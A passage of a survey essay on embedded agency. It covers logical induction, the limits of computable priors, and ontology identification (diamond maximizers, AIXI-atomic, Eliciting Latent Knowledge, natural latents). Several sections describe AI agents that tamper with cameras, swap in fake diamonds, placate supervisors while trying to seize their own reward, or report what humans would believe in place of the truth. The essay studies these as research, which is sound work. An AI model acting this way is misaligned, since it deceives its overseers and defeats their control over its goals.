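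A logical inductor also develops a form of trust in its own later probabilities. On any efficiently generated list of sentences, the probability it gives a sentence today approaches the probability it expects to give that sentence later. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 95%, it gives that sentence a probability of at least 95%. This self-trust is probabilistic, whereas Löb's theorem limits the self-trust a system can have through formal proof. The rule has to be approximate because of self-referring sentences. If a sentence is true only when its later probability is below 50%, then it is false when that probability is exactly 50%, so the inductor shouldn't give it a 50% probability on that condition.

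### What a slow reasoner still lacks

These results all describe the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may be very slow and that their algorithm is impractical. They also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices for the first million days could be nonsense. The criterion alone therefore guarantees nothing about an agent that has to act within that time, though a particular algorithm might do well sooner.

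The inductor must also have enough computing power to simulate a growing number of traders, so Garrabrant and colleagues give it more every day. An embedded agent, like the finite learners that Lewandowski and colleagues described in 2025, may never get more. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, also from 2025, have the opposite strengths to logical induction, since they limit an agent's losses but not its computing, and a theory for Emmy would have to limit both.

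Garrabrant and colleagues also had to give up an attractive property proposed by the logician Haim Gaifman. A reasoner with this property becomes certain of a general law if it eventually sees every instance of the law. No computable method can do this for arithmetic and also have coherent beliefs in the limit. If a program runs forever but no one can prove it, a logical inductor never becomes certain that it runs forever. But it does learn not to expect the program to halt within any number of steps that a computer could calculate in advance.

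Logical induction also isn't a theory of action. The algorithm doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about, so it may use a vast amount of computation on sentences that don't affect any choice. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear whether their inductor gives sensible answers about impossible events, such as a deterministic agent taking the bill that it provably won't take. They are also unsure whether it solves the problem of old evidence.

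### Omniscience as an ideal

A defender of the Bayesian agent may reply that logical omniscience is only an ideal, which real agents can try to approximate, just as physicists learn from frictionless planes that don't exist. But an ideal is a useful guide only if agents that approximate it better also behave more like it. The steering theorem shows that this can fail, since an agent with a computable prior can learn more and more theorems without its beliefs getting any closer to a coherent limit.

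Neth raises a similar difficulty for Solomonoff induction. Suppose an agent has seen ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the agent expects another zero. In an odd enough language, the second program is shorter, and the agent expects a one. Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If a 1,000-bit program in one language can translate programs from another, a predictor using the first language has a total log loss at most about 693 nats higher than one using the second, however long the sequence is.

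This reply applies to the exact priors, which no computer can calculate. Computable approximations can disagree forever. Let $P$ be any computable prior, and let $s$ be the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which $P$ gives the lower probability, as in the argument for misspecification. Since $s$ is computable, so is a prior $R$ that gives half its weight to $s$ and half to $P$. If the data follow $s$, each bit at least doubles the odds that $R$ gives to $s$. After ten bits, $R$ gives $s$ more than 99.9% of its weight, while $P$ never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Someone could arrive at $R$ by approximating Solomonoff's prior in a language in which the program for $s$ is very short.

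Neth concludes that the defender faces a dilemma. If the ideal is the exact prior, its different versions converge, but no person or machine can use it to make predictions. If the ideal is whatever a computer can approximate, approximations based on different languages may never converge, and the prior is less objective than its defenders hoped. One can still use the exact prior to judge predictions after the fact, but an agent can't calculate how far its own predictions fall short of it.

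Logical inductors avoid some of this disagreement. Any two will eventually price an efficiently listed series of theorems near \$1. They will also price the claim that a distant digit of π has a particular value near 10 cents, if no efficient trader can predict the digits. They agree because the logical induction criterion forces them to learn any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, whatever prices they started with. They don't have to learn patterns that take longer to find. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, each inductor's price for it converges to a value strictly between zero and \$1, but two inductors may never agree on that value.

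## Finding the objects of a goal inside a learned model

An agent could know every consequence of its hypotheses and still not know whether it is achieving its goal. Suppose it has found a program that simulates the universe, and it can read any part of the program's memory at any step. If its goal is to make diamonds, it still needs to know which patterns in that memory represent diamonds. This problem, called *ontology identification*, challenges the assumption of a fixed ontology.

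### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that would create about as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on a powerful enough computer. He counts any nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom, and counts a carbon atom as diamond for as long as it shares electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's utility is then

$$U = \sum_a \tau(a),$$

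where the sum runs over all carbon atoms in the history of the universe, and $\tau(a)$ is the time that atom $a$ spends as diamond, measured by a clock that travels with it. A one-gram diamond has about $5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms, so each year of its existence adds about $5 \times 10^{22}$ atom-years. (This ignores the atoms on its surface, which have fewer carbon neighbours.)

Yudkowsky chose diamond because physics defines it clearly. If someone can't specify an agent that makes people happy, the reason may be that "happy" is vague and complicated. That can't explain why nobody knows how to specify a diamond maximizer, even with unlimited computing power.

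### Pictures of diamonds

AIXI maximises a reward that arrives with its percepts. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky started, explains why rewarding AIXI whenever its camera shows a diamond would fail to make it produce diamonds. The agent could take control of the camera and show it pictures. If a diamond costs \$1,000 to make and a photograph costs \$1, and both produce the same percepts, an agent with limited resources will use the photograph.

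Soares describes the same failure in an agent whose reward depends on seeing smiling faces. Better sensors would be harder to deceive, but the agent would still pursue the real goal only if that were the easiest way to get the reward. Human supervisors could punish it whenever they caught it interfering with the camera. But once it had learned that they controlled its reward, it would have reason to keep them happy while looking for a way to take control of the reward itself.

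Designers can't easily rule out every trick in advance. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary search for a circuit that oscillates found one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Hutter's argument that tampering wouldn't help AIXI survive hardly applies here, because putting a photograph in front of a camera doesn't endanger anyone.

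Soares concludes that we have to judge an agent by what happens in the world as well as by what it observes. The agent's goal therefore has to refer to something in its model of the world.

### A predictor that no one can read

AIXI's models are programs, and only their outputs have a fixed meaning, as predictions of percepts. Suppose one program simulates a laboratory and represents each atom by its atomic number and a list of its neighbours. Another program runs the same simulation but encrypts its memory. A rule that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours by looking for the number 6 would work on the first program but give a meaningless result on the second. More evidence wouldn't help the agent choose between the programs, because they predict the same percepts.

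A program can also predict well without directly simulating the agent's surroundings. Arbital gives the example of a program that simulates a different universe, in which a very advanced civilisation evolves and works out what AIXI will see next. To count diamonds using this program, a rule would have to find the civilisation in the program's memory, decode its thoughts and find the concept closest to "diamond". Even then, the civilisation might never have calculated how much diamond there is in AIXI's world.

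We may know what diamonds are but not how a model represents them. Arbital calls this difficulty *unknown representation* and contrasts it with *unknown substrate*, which means not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus contains protons and protons contain quarks, but quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered.

### AIXI-atomic

Programmers could avoid the problem of unknown representations by making every hypothesis use the same format. Arbital gives the example of programmers who do this but know only the physics of about 1900. Their agent, *AIXI-atomic*, considers only simulated worlds of indivisible atoms. Each atom has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms, and the agent can apply it to any future it considers.

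The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the simulated worlds add rules to classical physics so that they reproduce everything the programmers have seen. These rules are needed because classical physics fails for some familiar phenomena (it implies that hot objects give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths). The second is that each world contains a single computer that nothing can damage, and a fixed rule translates the light that reaches its camera into the agent's percepts. The example then has four steps.

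1. The agent gives each atomic world a prior probability and conditions on its percepts. It chooses the action that leads to the most diamond on average across these worlds. As long as it sees only ordinary chemistry, this works.
2. The agent sees evidence of nuclear physics. For example, a radioactive sample turns into a different element, although the agent's simple hypotheses say that atoms never change type.
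3. Those hypotheses fail, and the agent has none that describe nuclei directly. The simplest one that still fits is an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the camera receives.
4. In such a world, the objects we call diamonds are data in the computer's memory. The utility function ignores them, so the agent tries to maximise the amount of diamond outside the simulation.

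Arbital says it isn't obvious how the agent would then behave. If it turned a tonne of graphite into diamond, its utility would not increase, because no type-6 atom outside the simulation would have gained a neighbour. If it thought the outer computer stored data in diamond, it might try to make the simulation use more memory.

The agent could make no diamonds and still predict well, so its prediction errors wouldn't reveal the problem. Indivisible atoms can form a computer, so if the simulated worlds can be any size, one of them can produce any percepts that a program can print. If describing that computer takes 10,000 bits more than describing nuclear physics directly, the log-loss guarantee limits the agent's extra loss to about 6,900 nats over its entire life. Once the agent has incurred that loss, its forecasts could be excellent.

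### Disbelief and indifference

Arbital also describes AIXI-atomic as an agent that cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms. It defends this as an exact equivalence. Let $A$ be the set of atomic worlds and $N$ the set of nuclear ones. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$\sum_{w \in A} P(w)\,U(w,a) \;+\; \sum_{w \in N} P(w)\,U(w,a).$$

If the agent gives every nuclear world probability zero, the sum over $N$ is zero. If it gives nuclear worlds positive probability but all the same utility $c$, the sum is $c\,P(N)$ whatever it does, since its actions don't change which physics is true. In either case, only the atomic worlds affect its choice.

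Suppose the agent can either press graphite into diamonds or flash a signal. Pressing the graphite would make 100 diamonds if the world is nuclear, and none otherwise. Flashing the signal would lead to 5 diamonds outside the simulation if the world is atomic, and none otherwise.

| Agent | Value of pressing graphite | Value of flashing the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the world is atomic | 0 | 5 |
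| 99.9% sure that the world is nuclear, but gives all nuclear worlds a utility of 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 99.9% sure that the world is nuclear, and counts diamonds in both kinds | 99.9 | 0.005 |

The agents in the top two rows disagree almost completely about physics, but both flash the signal. Savage's theory contains the same equivalence. It gives an event probability zero exactly when a person is indifferent between any two acts that differ only if that event occurs.

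Someone who added nuclear worlds to AIXI-atomic's hypothesis space would therefore still have to define diamond in those worlds to make the agent produce it.

### Rebinding a goal

The common-sense solution is for the agent to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and carry on as before. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding*. The agent needs a new utility function, stated in terms of the objects in its new model, that captures what its designers meant by the old one. The article says that nobody has even a candidate formula for this, although Peter de Blanc had proposed a method for simple finite models in 2011. Reverse Bayesianism can't provide this new function because it constrains only the agent's probabilities.

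Programmers today could give the agent quantum physics from the start. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and another discovery could cause the same problem.

Even an agent that understood the new physics perfectly might not know how to rebind its goal. Most carbon atoms have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds. Suppose the agent can make either 100 grams of diamond from carbon-14 or 60 grams from ordinary carbon. It should make the carbon-14 diamond if "carbon" means any nucleus with six protons, and the ordinary diamond if "carbon" means six protons and six neutrons. The old model had only one kind of carbon atom, so it fits both definitions equally well, and no experiment can show which one the agent ought to care about. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, but he could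 only specify this because he already knew about neutrons.

Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. When they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to value an animal that has some of those parts, such as the ability to plan, but not others, such as complex language. They could agree on every fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about this, so a formula for rebinding "person" would build in one of the disputed answers.

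The article suggests separating the formal part of the problem from such borderline cases. A formula might specify how to rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only kind, and the agent could ask its programmers about the borderline cases. But it would have to find the programmers in its new model. If it had defined them as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, the new model would contain no programmers.

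### Learning what the words mean

An unsigned comment on the Arbital article argues that the problem is an artifact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent by hand, which everyone agrees would be hopeless for real human goals. The agent could instead learn from its percepts what "diamond" refers to, and do so again when its theory of physics changed.

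This is a good objection to writing goals in a fixed format, as AIXI-atomic's programmers did. But the agent still has to learn the right concept from its lessons. If the lessons are photographs labeled "diamond", then "is a diamond" and "looks like a diamond on camera" fit them equally well. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thinks the diamond example is a strange way to describe it.

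John Wentworth gives a different description in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He represents a person as a Bayesian agent who maximises the expected value of a utility function $u(X)$. The variables $X$ belong to the person's own model of the world, and most of them are *latent*, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees and other people's happiness are both latent variables in this sense. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy, though they will never find out. A false belief that the friend is happy wouldn't satisfy that hope.

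Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to work out what these latent variables correspond to in the environment, or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI system that is trying to help the person has to solve this problem. Suppose the system shows Anna pictures from 100 possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. Massacres take place in 40 of them, but the pictures show evidence of massacres in only 10, in news photographs. Anna ranks those 10 worlds at the bottom. The rule "Anna dislikes news of massacres" fits all her rankings, whereas "Anna dislikes massacres" wrongly predicts that she would rank the other 30 worlds low as well. If the system adopts the better-fitting rule, it may try to keep massacres out of the news.

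Anna's other choices may not reveal her values either. Suppose her utility is $u_1 + k\,u_2$, where $u_1$ depends on things she can affect and $u_2$ is the happiness of strangers she can't affect. Nothing she does changes $k\,u_2$, so she would behave the same way for any value of $k$.

Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to the variable. If Anna wants the ghost in her attic to be happy, a system that uses her model will try to please a ghost that doesn't exist. A system with a more accurate model has no variable for the ghost's happiness, so her utility function is undefined in that model. Wentworth expects many other concepts to correspond to something real. Trees, for instance, form a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like.

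One reply is that the system should replace Anna's beliefs with a better model only when she, on reflection, would trust that model more, and should leave her to decide what to do about the ghost. People do revise their goals when something they valued turns out not to exist. But the system would then have to learn how Anna thinks she should revise her goals, as well as what she wants now.

### One problem or several

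Pärnpuu (2016) argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems that need different solutions. Some involve changes in how finely a model describes the same things, and others involve changes in context.

| Kind of change | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be molecular motion | A law that links the old term to the new one |
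| Multiple realizability | Different patterns of brain activity can all be pain | A way to recognise what the patterns have in common |
| Incommensurability | "Mass" has different meanings in Newton's and Einstein's theories | An understanding of both theories |
| Environmental context | A language program that knows only letters encounters punctuation | A way to judge whether the wider context matters to its goal |
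| Social context | "Person" once excluded slaves in some societies | Knowledge of how people use the word and treat one another |

Pärnpuu calls the linking laws in the top row "bridge laws". They connect one theory to another, whereas Bensinger's bridge hypotheses connect the world to the agent. Pärnpuu expects cases with a bridge law to be the easiest to solve and cases of incommensurability the hardest. He doesn't rule out a general solution but thinks researchers should begin with the easier cases.

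His classification explains why a method that works for heat may be useless for pain. Still, even simple reduction can involve a question of value. Someone who had never heard of isotopes could accept either "six protons" or "six protons and six neutrons" as the bridge law for carbon.

One of his examples of environmental context may not belong on the list. He imagines an agent that drives people to work to promote economic growth, then learns how large the universe is and decides that each trip is insignificant. But dividing the value of every action by the same enormous number doesn't change which action is best. The agent would stop driving only if there were something more productive to do in the larger universe, in which case its designers had chosen the wrong goal.

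For Pärnpuu, a goal about something that doesn't exist is a separate problem. His example is an agent whose task is to find the sister of someone who has none. Wentworth's definition includes such cases, because an agent that hasn't yet found the sister can't know whether it faces a translation problem or a goal with no object.

### Is this a problem of embedding?

AIXI-atomic has none of the features that make embedded agents hard to understand. Nothing in the world can damage its computer, it has unlimited computing power, and its inputs and outputs are fixed. Yudkowsky describes a simplified problem, the *unreflective diamond maximizer*, in which the agent runs on a Cartesian computer of this kind and no other agent predicts it or resembles it. He thinks ontology identification is probably the main difficulty left. A diamond maximizer running on a physical computer would have further problems,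 such as the anvil problem. Wentworth also gives his Bayesian person a full Cartesian boundary so that embedding does not affect the argument.

An agent can therefore face this problem without being inside its world, being smaller than it, or lacking a true hypothesis about it. AIXI-atomic has no direct description of nuclear physics, but ordinary AIXI, in a computable world separate from it, has the true program among its hypotheses. It still has no rule for finding diamonds in that program.

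Demski and Garrabrant nevertheless discuss ontological crises as part of the problem of embedded world-models. An agent smaller than its world needs high-level models, which contain tables and chairs instead of atoms. It has to switch to more detailed models when necessary, and the levels may not match or may even contradict each other. An ontological crisis is an especially serious mismatch, in which a better model leaves out the objects the agent values. A reader of their survey objected that this is a strange place for the topic, since a Cartesian agent could have the same problem.

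An agent doesn't have to be embedded to have this problem, but one with limited computing power will probably have it more often. AIXI-atomic changes its model only when new evidence requires it, whereas a limited agent may also change its model to save computation. Suppose Emmy begins by tracking individual carbon atoms and then finds it easier to track whole crystals. She now represents a one-carat diamond, which contains about $10^{22}$ atoms, as a single object with a weight. She hasn't learned any new physics, but she has to restate a goal about atoms as a goal about crystals. According to Arbital, a realistic diamond maximizer will probably face changes like this long before it discovers new physics.

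High-level models also give goals some protection. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people value seems to exist only in such models, so human values can survive a complete change in fundamental physics. If Emmy had always thought of diamonds as hard, clear stones that come out of the ground, the discovery of the nucleus wouldn't have affected her goal. A discovery about the stones themselves would give her more trouble. If a laboratory learned to grow diamonds that no jeweller could tell from mined ones, she would have to decide whether she wanted those too.

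## Carrying a goal over to a new ontology

An agent that replaces its model of the world can keep its goal only if it can connect the objects in the new model with those in the old one. Some proposals for doing this compare the structures of the two models. Others restrict the form a model can take, or train a translator on examples.

### Matching states by how they behave

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a method for agents whose models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a percept that depends on that state. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving between any two states after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each percept in each state.

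The agent has a utility function $U$ on the states of its old model, $O_0$, but now believes a new model, $O_1$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{t} \phi(t \mid s)\,U(t).$$

The map should depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models are nearly identical apart from their labels, the map should come close to a simple relabelling. To achieve this, de Blanc adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones. (Despite its name, it may not be an exact inverse.) He then requires each model to simulate the other as well as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give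 roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar percepts. The agent therefore chooses both maps to minimise

$$\sum_x \Bigl[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Bigr] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two matrices. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description. His printed formula has an extra map in each, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices.)

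His example is an agent in a corridor that it thinks has four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. It found several different local optima, and the best one gave this map:

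| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only location 5 maps to the old right end, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect. The map also works for goals that depend on every location. If the old utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

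Unlike rules that look for a particular symbol in a model's memory, this method would still work if the model were encrypted with a fixed key, because encryption only relabels the states and the best map would still match them correctly. But finding that map may be infeasible. A model that tracks 100 yes-or-no facts has $2^{100}$ states, and a map between two such models has about $10^{60}$ entries.

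The method also can't recover a goal about something that has no distinctive effects. Suppose Anna's old model has two states, one in which a friend who disappeared is happy and one in which the friend is unhappy. Neither state ever changes or affects her percepts. Her new model has two states just like them. A map that swaps the two states gets the same perfect score of zero as one that matches "happy" with "happy", so the search could reverse her goal.

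De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and intractable for large models, and offers it as a starting point. The method assumes the agent's actions and percepts never change. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors, the models use time steps of different lengths, or their states are continuous. He also questions the distinction between not knowing which model is right and not knowing which state the world is in. One could instead give the agent a single large model with utilities for only some of the model's states, and have it generalise to the rest.

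### Models with readable parts

A large model would be easier to translate if it were divided into recognisable objects and categories. The Arbital article on ontology identification suggests allowing only hypotheses of this kind. For example, an agent might consider only *dynamic Bayesian networks*, in which each variable at one time depends on specified variables at the previous time. These networks can represent any computer with limited memory, so the restriction doesn't rule out many worlds. But unlike an arbitrary program, a network shows what causes what. A designer could then define a diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

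The definition still needs work because a picture has many causes, including the light, the lens and the person who put the diamond in front of the camera. A richer language might help if the most probable hypotheses in it already grouped similar objects into categories. One of these categories might be diamond, and the designer would only have to find it. The designer could search by description, such as "things with six of one kind of smaller part, each bound to four similar things". The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed, and consult its programmers if it found more than one match.

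A model can be hard to interpret even when it is written in a readable language. The Game of Life is a dynamic Bayesian network, since each cell depends only on itself and its eight neighbours one step earlier. Its cells can also form a computer that runs any program. Suppose the simplest network that predicts the agent's percepts is a grid like this, running a simulation of our physics. We could inspect every variable and causal link, but a picture of a diamond would be caused by a pattern in the simulated computer's memory. A search for things bound to four similar things would fail as AIXI-atomic did, finding either nothing or some irrelevant arrangement of cells.

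The approach therefore requires the right model to be simpler, in the chosen language, than any model that simulates it indirectly. Designers could make this more likely by choosing a language suited to the physics they know, but the agent may need a new ontology because that physics is wrong.

A stranger problem with the causal definition is that the most probable cause of the agent's percepts depends on what else the agent thinks exists. If it believes that distant, very advanced civilisations are running many simulations of agents like itself, it may conclude that its pictures of diamonds probably come from a simulation. Those civilisations could then influence what it counts as a diamond by choosing what to simulate.

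### Training a translator

Neural networks learn their own representations of the world, which nobody designs to be readable. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get honest answers from such a network. They imagine a building called the SmartVault, whose many sensors and moving parts protect a diamond from thieves. A trained predictor takes recent video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

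Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that makes the video from every camera look fine. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards.

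Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. To see what might go wrong, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is.

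They want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which calculates the person's variables from the predictor's. In this example, it would search the points for the diamond and report its location. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Label from people |
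|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A plan replaces it with a perfect fake | No | Yes | None, because people can't tell |

The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people label correctly, so training on those cases can't favour one over the other. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 20 cases out of 10,000, a perfect translator is marked wrong on 20 answers and a perfect simulator on none.

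Better data would eliminate some bad reporters. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would do as well on them as the translator. AI assistants could then teach people more science so that people could label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow, so the predictor could still use facts that no person understands.

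As a last resort, people could adopt whatever network predicts best and use it to label the data. But this network might have no variable for diamonds, in which case they would have to work out how it represents the diamond before they could label anything. Christiano and colleagues call this part of the problem ontology identification.

One could also try to favour the translator during training, for example by penalising complicated reporters. This works only if translating is simpler than simulating a person. The more the predictor's model differs from ours, the more complicated the translator must be, but the simulator needs only a model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties and find them insufficient.

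*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a strategy once someone can describe one plausible case where it fails. Its argument therefore doesn't show that training usually produces a human simulator, and the report says it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. But a diamond maximizer has to rely on its translation in the cases nobody can check, so it needs a reason to expect that translation to be right.

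### How far could automatic translation go?

Christiano and colleagues ask only for honest answers to clear questions. Some researchers have argued that a method for getting even these would have implausibly strong consequences. Suppose a method always finds a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't label. One could add the newly answered cases to the training data and run the method again. Since none of the reporters gives a false "yes", one could combine them all without introducing one. If there were always a predictor that made another step possible, the process could stop only when it had answered every case.

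This would give the method information that it seems to have no way of getting. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule, the dog's organs would all look normal, but it would starve because its body couldn't use the molecules in ordinary food. Mirroring a diamond or turning a dog around, in contrast, changes nothing that the owner would care about. Telling which changes matter requires knowing what people value in dogs and diamonds, but the method's training data contained only factual answers to easy questions. The argument's supporters conclude that such a method probably can't exist, although they have not proved this or shown that the repeated process would ever end.

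Critics reply that the argument's surprising conclusion depends on cases that Christiano and colleagues had excluded. Whether a mirrored dog is healthy may have no clear answer, unlike whether a perfect fake is the original diamond. If unclear cases are included, it is no longer plausible that some predictor always makes the next step possible. A reporter could also answer "unclear", and a planner that required a clear "yes" would then leave the dog alone.

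This is a good reply for the vault but less convincing for the dog, because the reporter would need to recognise that the case is unclear. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would examine the dog and say it was healthy. The question "Will it be able to digest its food?" has a clear answer and would reveal the problem, but somebody has to think of asking it.

### Concepts that other models must contain

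John Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, has also tried to find out when a translation must exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two Bayesian agents, here called Anna and Ben, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent uses a latent variable to explain how the parts are connected, but the two variables may be completely different. Anna wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Ben's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

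Two conditions matter. A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if the two parts are independent given $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

It satisfies *redundancy* if either part alone is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately one. You can find the temperature by measuring any sizeable region of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about those in a distant region.

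Wentworth and Lorell assume that Anna's and Ben's variables both satisfy mediation. They prove that Anna's variable is then a function of each mediating variable Ben could use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Both directions have short proofs. Suppose Anna's variable satisfies redundancy, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal. Given Ben's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant. So once Ben's variable is known, Anna's has only one possible value. For the other direction, Ben could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. If Anna's variable is a function of Ben's in both cases, each part alone determines it, which is redundancy.

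The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely at first. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Suppose Anna thinks about which side came up more often in the first batch, while Ben thinks about the coin's exact bias. Ben's variable satisfies mediation exactly. Anna's nearly satisfies redundancy, since the second batch usually has the same majority as the first. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Anna's variable, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and most of this comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that Ben's variable leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Anna's, and a more careful calculation lowers that bound to 0.058.

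Translating in the other direction is harder. Anna's variable, the majority, fails mediation because it can account for at most one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. The exact bias fails redundancy because no finite number of tosses is enough to determine all its decimal places.

Ben could round the bias to one of ten equal bands. A batch would then leave about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the band, but the band would leave unexplained about 1 bit of the information the batches share. Narrower bands would reduce the second error and increase the first. Longer batches allow narrower bands, but they don't make both errors small at once. The errors do matter less as the batches get longer, because the amount of shared information keeps growing. So the bias is only roughly a natural latent, and only for large batches of tosses, since a single toss gives very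 little information about it.

### What the theorem requires of a concept

Ordinary concepts can violate each of the theorem's conditions. Redundancy fails for anything that leaves too few traces. Nothing in Anna's surroundings reveals whether her missing friend is happy, and a perfect cover-up could hide a massacre. Similarly, a tampered-with camera in the SmartVault doesn't reveal where the diamond is. One could choose other parts of the world that do reveal it, but the person and the predictor would then need to make the same predictions about those parts.

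Mediation requires that a variable explain everything the two parts have in common. Knowing that two leaves come from trees doesn't explain why both are turning yellow, which also depends on the season. The theorem also assumes that both agents divide the world into the same parts. When an agent replaces a model based on atoms with one based on quantum fields, the two models may share only the agent's percepts.

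A goal about diamonds is easier to carry over to a new ontology than most goals. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two distant pieces of one crystal, either piece shows what kind of crystal it is, and the kind explains most of what the pieces have in common. A nuclear theory that makes the same predictions about the pieces and explains their similarity must therefore also determine the kind of crystal. But if the agent learns to weigh atoms, it will find that the pieces also share the same mix of carbon isotopes. "Diamond" then no longer satisfies mediation, and the new natural latent includes the mix. The theorem doesn't determine whether a goal about diamonds should depend on that mix.

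It also ignores computing time. If Ben's model were an encrypted simulation, his variable could determine Anna's, but decrypting it might take longer than the age of the universe. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, who devised the untrollable prior over mathematical statements, proposed a related theory called *condensation* in 2025. It deals with many variables at once, some more general than others. Demski explains the name in *Condensation and Relevance*. Condensation sorts information into separate droplets, so that one can answer a typical question by looking at only a few, whereas ordinary data compression mixes all the information together.

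*Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. If the topic is animals, each of three words is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog". If it is tools, each is equally likely to be "hammer" or "saw". A *representation* stores pieces of information and labels each piece with the words it is about. The pieces labelled with a word must be enough to reconstruct it. Answering a question about a set of words requires reading every piece labelled with any of them, and a representation scores better when this takes fewer bits.

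| What the representation stores | Bits read for a question about words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Each word in full | 4 |
| The topic, labelled with all three words, and one further bit for each word | 3 |
| The topic, labelled only with words 2 and 3, one further bit for each of those, and word 1 in full | 4 |

Words 1 and 2 contain only 3 bits of information between them because they share a topic. With the first and last representations, answering the question requires reading the topic twice, which wastes a bit.

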